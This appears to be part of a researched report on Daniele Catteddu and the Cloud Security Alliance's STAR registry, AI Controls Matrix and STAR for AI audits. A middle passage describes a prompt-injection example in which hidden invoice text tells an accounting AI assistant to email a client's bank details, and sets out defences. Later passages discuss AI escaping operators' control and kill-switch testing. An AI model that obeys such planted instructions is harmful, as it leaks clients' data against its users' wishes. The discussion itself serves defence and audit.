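These totals combine self-assessments with outside audits, and CSA gives no breakdown by level when it announces them. They also overstate the number of companies, because one provider can list several services. The growth is good evidence that providers find a listing useful, but weak evidence of how many have had an independent audit. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA Security Trust Assurance and Risk (STAR) Registry Reaches Notable Landmark* (2021), Catteddu said the registry had "fast become a mandate" for business customers, but he gave no figures for how many of them require it.

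Criticism of self-assessment began within days of STAR's announcement. Channel Futures' *CSA Registry Strives for Security Transparency of Providers* (2011) warned readers that the providers wrote the entries themselves. CSA has responded mainly by offering Level 2. It has also added an optional service that uses AI to score the questionnaire. A provider pays $595, or nothing if it is a corporate member of CSA, for up to ten attempts and advice on improving its answers. This should reduce vague replies, but the software scores what the provider has written, so a provider could use the advice to improve its answers without improving its security.

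Outside audits have weaknesses too. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *White Paper released within the EU-SEC project* (2019) argued that auditors examine most cloud services too rarely and that this may lead to security vulnerabilities. A summary of EU-SEC on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, also criticises certificates that apply to a single point in time. Both were promoting continuous auditing as the solution, but their criticism is sound. CSA's own researcher, Pannetrat, agreed with it but pointed out that large providers undergo so many overlapping audits that an auditor is almost always on site. Small providers are unlikely to get that much attention.

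The scope of a certificate can be unclear too. Polo Strategico Nazionale, which runs a national cloud for Italian public bodies, has a Level 2 certificate. Bureau Veritas' *CSA STAR Level 2* (2024) lists the company's address in Rome as the certified site. A ministry would have to ask how far the audit covered the data centres that hold its files.

Italy is also the clearest example of a government using STAR. Companies that wanted to sell online software to public bodies had to qualify with AgID, the national agency for digital government. They needed either an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate extended with two cloud standards or a published STAR self-assessment. This gave STAR official recognition but let a company's own answers replace an independent audit. Cloud infrastructure providers did not have this option and needed the certificate.

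In *The Italian Agency for National Cybersecurity Embraces the STAR Program* (2022), Catteddu and his colleague DiMaria welcomed Italy's interest in STAR. The agency, known as ACN, took over the approval of cloud services in January 2023 and issued new rules in June 2024. It is unclear how much weight it still gives to STAR. Under the new rules, described in ACN's *Regolamento per le Infrastrutture Digitali e per i Servizi Cloud* (2024), the agency can test a provider's systems for vulnerabilities itself, including on the provider's premises. A provider that no longer meets the requirements normally has 45 days to correct the problem before ACN withdraws its approval.

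## What is his part in CSA's AI programmes, and what does he say about AI risk?

Catteddu's best-documented role in CSA's AI work is as an author and spokesman. He introduced STAR for AI, which extends STAR to AI services, in *Can GenAI Services Be Trusted?* (Catteddu, 2025). In July 2025 he presented the list of requirements behind it in *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025), and a month later he wrote a guide for heads of security, *Strategic Implementation of the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025). When CSA expanded its outside audits of AI services in November 2026, he and Jim Reavis spoke for the organisation.

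It is harder to tell how much of the matrix is his own work. He writes "we" in his articles and describes a team of volunteers from industry, universities and government who also used generative AI tools. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, credits the current version to CSA's Security Controls Catalog Working Group and the wider research community, without naming individuals. It is unclear whether Catteddu led the working group.

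### The AI Controls Matrix

The AI Controls Matrix (AICM) extends CSA's Cloud Controls Matrix to AI. CSA released a draft for review at the end of 2024. Seventeen of its 18 subject areas, or "domains", came from the cloud matrix. The new one, model security, covers threats to the AI model itself, such as theft or tampering.

The draft had 242 control objectives. Of these, 37 (about 15%) applied only to AI, 183 to both AI and cloud services, and 22 only to the cloud. The overlap makes sense because AI services run on ordinary servers, and a thief who breaks into one can copy a model as well as a customer database. But a company could meet most of the objectives and still be weak on the AI-only ones, so a buyer should look at those separately.

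CSA published the first full version in July 2025 with 243 objectives. The current version, 1.1, dates from June 2026 and has 247, including 13 in the model security domain. The matching questionnaire, the AI-CAIQ, has 320 questions.

The matrix shows who is responsible for each objective, which matters because an AI service often involves several companies. The accountancy practice's invoice assistant might come from a small software firm that pays an AI developer to use its model, which runs on a third company's servers. If the assistant leaks an invoice, each company could blame the others. ENISA's 2009 framework divided security tasks between a customer and a provider, while the AICM divides them among cloud providers, model providers, application providers, customers and the companies that connect models to other services.

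CSA also compares the matrix with other standards and laws. According to Bregkou, 145 of the 247 objectives have a full counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001, but only 50 have one in the EU's AI Act and 18 in the AI risk guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. She explains that the Act and the NIST guidance deliberately leave most infrastructure security to other documents.

These figures measure how much of the matrix the other documents cover, not how much of the AI Act a company would satisfy by following the matrix. In July 2025 Catteddu promised "reverse mappings" to check the AICM itself for gaps. Resilient Cyber's favourable review, *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*, pointed out that regulators did not require the matrix when it came out.

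### From a hidden instruction to a questionnaire answer

One of the AI-specific objectives concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. For example, a supplier's invoice could contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the accountants' AI assistant to email the client's bank details to an outside address. A person wouldn't see the instruction, but the assistant would read it along with its legitimate instructions and might follow it.

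The matrix covers this threat under AIS-15, in its application and interface security domain. The software firm could respond by having the assistant treat text from invoices as untrusted, requiring a person to approve every outgoing email, and regularly testing the assistant with malicious invoices. CSA publishes separate advice for each type of company. For example, its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) goes through the controls for companies that develop and train models.

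The firm then reports on its defences in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), which sets questions beside the control specifications. In a useful answer, the firm would describe the approval step and say how often hidden instructions got past its defences in recent tests.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) allowed a company to answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps if it documented them, with a plan and a date for fixing them. This is reasonable if customers read the explanations, but anyone who only counts the yeses will overestimate how complete the controls are.

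For an objective on legal compliance, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tells auditors to review the licences for training data and assess whether safeguards such as bias mitigation are in place. It is much easier for an auditor to establish that a safeguard exists than to determine how well it works.

### How STAR for AI checks a provider

At Level 1, a provider fills in the AI-CAIQ and publishes it in the STAR registry. The provider can also submit its answers to Valid-AI-ted, CSA's automated grading service, and earn a badge if they pass.

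Level 2 adds an outside check. The table shows the four routes described in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Get Listed or Manage Your Listing*.

| Route | Who checks | What the assessment covers |
|---|---|---|
| Certification, security | Accredited certification body | ISO/IEC 27001 and the AICM |
| Certification, AI management | Accredited certification body | ISO/IEC 42001 and the AICM |
| Certification, combined | Accredited certification body | Both ISO standards and the AICM |
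| Attestation | Accredited assessment firm | SOC 2 and the AICM |

The security route suits a company that already has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and doesn't want a separate management system for AI. CSA considers the combined route the broadest and recommends it for highly regulated industries. All four routes require an AI-CAIQ that has passed Valid-AI-ted. For certifications, the auditor must submit the result to CSA, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR for AI Level 2 Certification* (2026). This makes it harder for a provider to misrepresent what the auditor found.

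Catugal reported the November 2026 announcement as the launch of Level 2, but CSA had introduced a weaker version a year earlier. Reavis (2025) called that version "provisional" when he set out the plan for it in *Announcing the AI Controls Matrix and ISO/IEC 42001 Mapping*. To qualify, a company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a questionnaire that had passed Valid-AI-ted. An outside auditor had examined the company's management system for the certificate, but nobody independent had to check its answers about the AICM.

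That was much less than Catteddu had described in August 2025. In his guide, he told companies to expect a visit from the assessors, interviews with staff, technical tests and an evaluation of all the AICM controls. The 2026 routes are closer to his description because the auditor now has to cover the AICM too, but it is unclear whether technical tests are compulsory.

Few companies are known to have reached Level 2. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced the first two, Microsoft and Zendesk, that November. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) credits them with "full Level 2 certification", which overstates what the provisional version required. BriefGlance's *Andesite AI Secures Cloud Security Alliance AI-STAR Level 2 Certification* reports that Andesite qualified in January 2026, the third company to do so. There is no good current count of Level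 2 companies or of AI self-assessments.

Some well-known names in the registry are also weaker evidence than they seem. When STAR for AI opened in October 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance named Anthropic and Sierra as "early leaders" because they had posted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which were not assessments against the AICM. Since July 2026, companies have also been able to display a certificate under AIUC-1, a separate standard for AI agents, as Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*.

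### What he says about AI risk

In his January 2025 article, Catteddu defined a trustworthy generative AI service as one "committed to serving humanity responsibly and ethically via safe technologies". He added that the system behind it should be reliable, explainable and controllable, among other qualities, and should protect privacy, foster fairness and comply with the law.

STAR for AI covers less than this. Catteddu wrote in the same article that it would focus on cybersecurity and cover safety, privacy and transparency only as far as they related to cybersecurity. For example, a recruitment tool might deserve a good security assessment because it is well protected against hackers, but it would not be trustworthy by his definition if it treated older applicants unfairly.

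Catteddu saw many similarities between AI and the early days of cloud computing. Customers had once worried about where their data was, and now they worried about who was using it to train AI. In both cases the law was confusing and standards were immature. But he thought AI would reach further into society and people's private lives. He joked that the cloud had meant using someone else's computer, while AI meant using someone else's brain. He said people might trust AI's answers too much, a danger the cloud had not posed.

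He also called generative AI "a potential existential threat" and wrote that everyone was trapped in a "prisoner's dilemma" because nobody was willing to stop the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

The prisoner's dilemma is a problem from game theory. Suppose two AI companies would both prefer a slower, safer pace. A company can win the market by racing if its rival slows down, and it loses the market by slowing down if its rival races. Each company therefore does better by racing, whatever its rival does, and they end up in the fast race that neither wanted. A promise to slow down doesn't solve this, since each gains by breaking it, but a rule with a large enough penalty can.

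In line with this reasoning, Catteddu called for cooperative international agreements, transparent development and enforceable safety standards. He did not say who should enforce the standards or what the agreements should forbid.

Catteddu wrote that the geopolitical stakes of AI were on a scale last seen in the nuclear race of the Second World War, but he warned that talking about AI in these terms could hinder productive dialogue. Such talk encourages governments to treat one another as enemies in a contest that only one side can win, and they would need to cooperate to reach the agreements he wanted.

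In the article, he reported both sides of two disputes without choosing between them. Some people thought regulation was premature and possibly harmful, while others feared that society would quickly lose control without it. Some scientists wanted to slow or pause AI progress until they had better solutions to the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems act as people intend, while others wanted to bring the technology to market immediately. He was more favourable to the EU's AI Act, which he said aimed for a good balance between innovation, safety and accountability.

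His later statements are more practical and more promotional. In July 2025 he said that companies that built trust into AI from the start would become market leaders. In August he advised heads of security to list every AI system in use, including any that staff had adopted without approval. He also advised them to then write the AICM's requirements into suppliers' contracts, along with a right to audit and a duty to report incidents. This advice is useful, and a buyer can follow it without paying for a certificate.

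The August guide also misdescribes the matrix. Catteddu lists four AI-specific domains, including one for human oversight, but the matrix has only one domain that is new for AI, model security, and none devoted to human oversight. A note at the end credits the "support of Claude and ChatGPT", which might explain the error, though he could equally have made it himself.

In November 2026 he said that organisations needed practical ways to show that their governance was keeping pace with their use of AI. He did not return to superintelligence in these comments or in his two later articles.

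### Does a cloud security method reach the larger dangers?

The AICM only partly addresses them. Its controls against model theft, for example, could help keep a dangerous model away from criminals. But none of its nine threat categories, which include data poisoning, insecure suppliers and service failures, is specifically about an AI system escaping its operators' control. The closest is "loss of governance/compliance", which resembles the top risk in ENISA's 2009 assessment, a customer's loss of control to its provider.

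In January 2025 Catteddu wrote that auditors would judge a provider's controls by the risks its service was exposed to, as is usual in security assessments. This works well for online storage, because most of the harm from a failure falls on the provider and its customers. But a very capable AI system could harm people who had never used it, even if its provider had protected it perfectly from attack.

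CSA's sister charity, the CSAI Foundation, has acknowledged the gap. In April 2026 it announced an addition to STAR for AI in the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026). The foundation wrote that many existing controls were too abstract to validate, too static to capture what a system does while running, and too narrow to deal with failures of whole systems. The Cloud Security Alliance says the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving supported the launch.

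The annex will identify the AICM controls that matter most for catastrophic risks, add new ones and define the evidence auditors need. For example, an auditor might try to bypass the step where a person approves an AI system's actions, or check that a kill switch still works under pressure.

The foundation planned to write the controls between June and September 2026 and develop ways of testing them by the end of the year. Trials with AI developers, cloud providers and other companies would follow in the first half of 2027, and public registry entries in the second half. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026) noted in May that the announcement contained no specific control text. By its own schedule, the foundation should now have that text and be working on the tests, but it is unclear whether it does.

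The announcement does not name Catteddu, and there is no good evidence that he is working on the annex, although it deals with dangers like those he raised in 2025.

Even with a finished annex, an auditor could confirm that a kill switch worked during a test but would have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to judge whether the test was hard enough. Participation is also voluntary, so a company that fears falling behind, as in Catteddu's prisoner's dilemma, can refuse the audit. Governments or large customers could change that by buying only from audited companies, much as Italy set conditions for selling online software to its public bodies.

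### Can AI judge answers about AI?

At the end of his January 2025 article, Catteddu wrote that companies were increasingly using generative AI to carry out audits. He warned that they might come to depend on the technology to judge its own trustworthiness before they had a reliable way to measure the integrity of its decisions. Ten months later, CSA made automated grading a condition of Level 2.

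The grading service, Valid-AI-ted, began with cloud questionnaires in June 2025 and added AI ones that November. It grades a provider's answers for completeness, clarity and "governance maturity", using CSA benchmarks drawn from the guidelines for the AICM. CSA said at the June launch that the provider would receive a private report with a grade for every question and domain. Because the grades are private and providers can resubmit, a customer who sees the badge can't tell how many attempts the provider needed to pass.

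The software grades only written answers, so the AI being sold isn't used to evaluate itself. This makes the arrangement less circular than the one Catteddu feared. But a provider can use a chatbot to write the answers, and a well-written description of a safeguard that doesn't exist might pass.

CSA defends automated grading mainly on practical grounds. Reavis (2025) argued in *Valid-AI-ted* that software could review thousands of assessments consistently and give providers feedback in minutes, where manual spot checks took weeks. These are real advantages, but software can also repeat the same mistake across thousands of assessments. CSA could better answer Catteddu's warning by having experienced auditors grade a sample of the same questionnaires and publishing how often they agreed with the software. It is unclear whether CSA has done this.

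Human auditors are a stronger safeguard now that the 2026 routes require them to examine the AICM controls as well, but the Level 1 badge still depends on the software alone.

Reavis plans to expand the software's role by having it judge evidence, such as audit logs, directly from providers' systems 24 hours a day. That could reduce the dependence on what providers write about themselves, but it would also leave more of the judgement to AI. In his January 2025 article, Catteddu listed continuous auditing and assessment by generative AI among the methods CSA was exploring.
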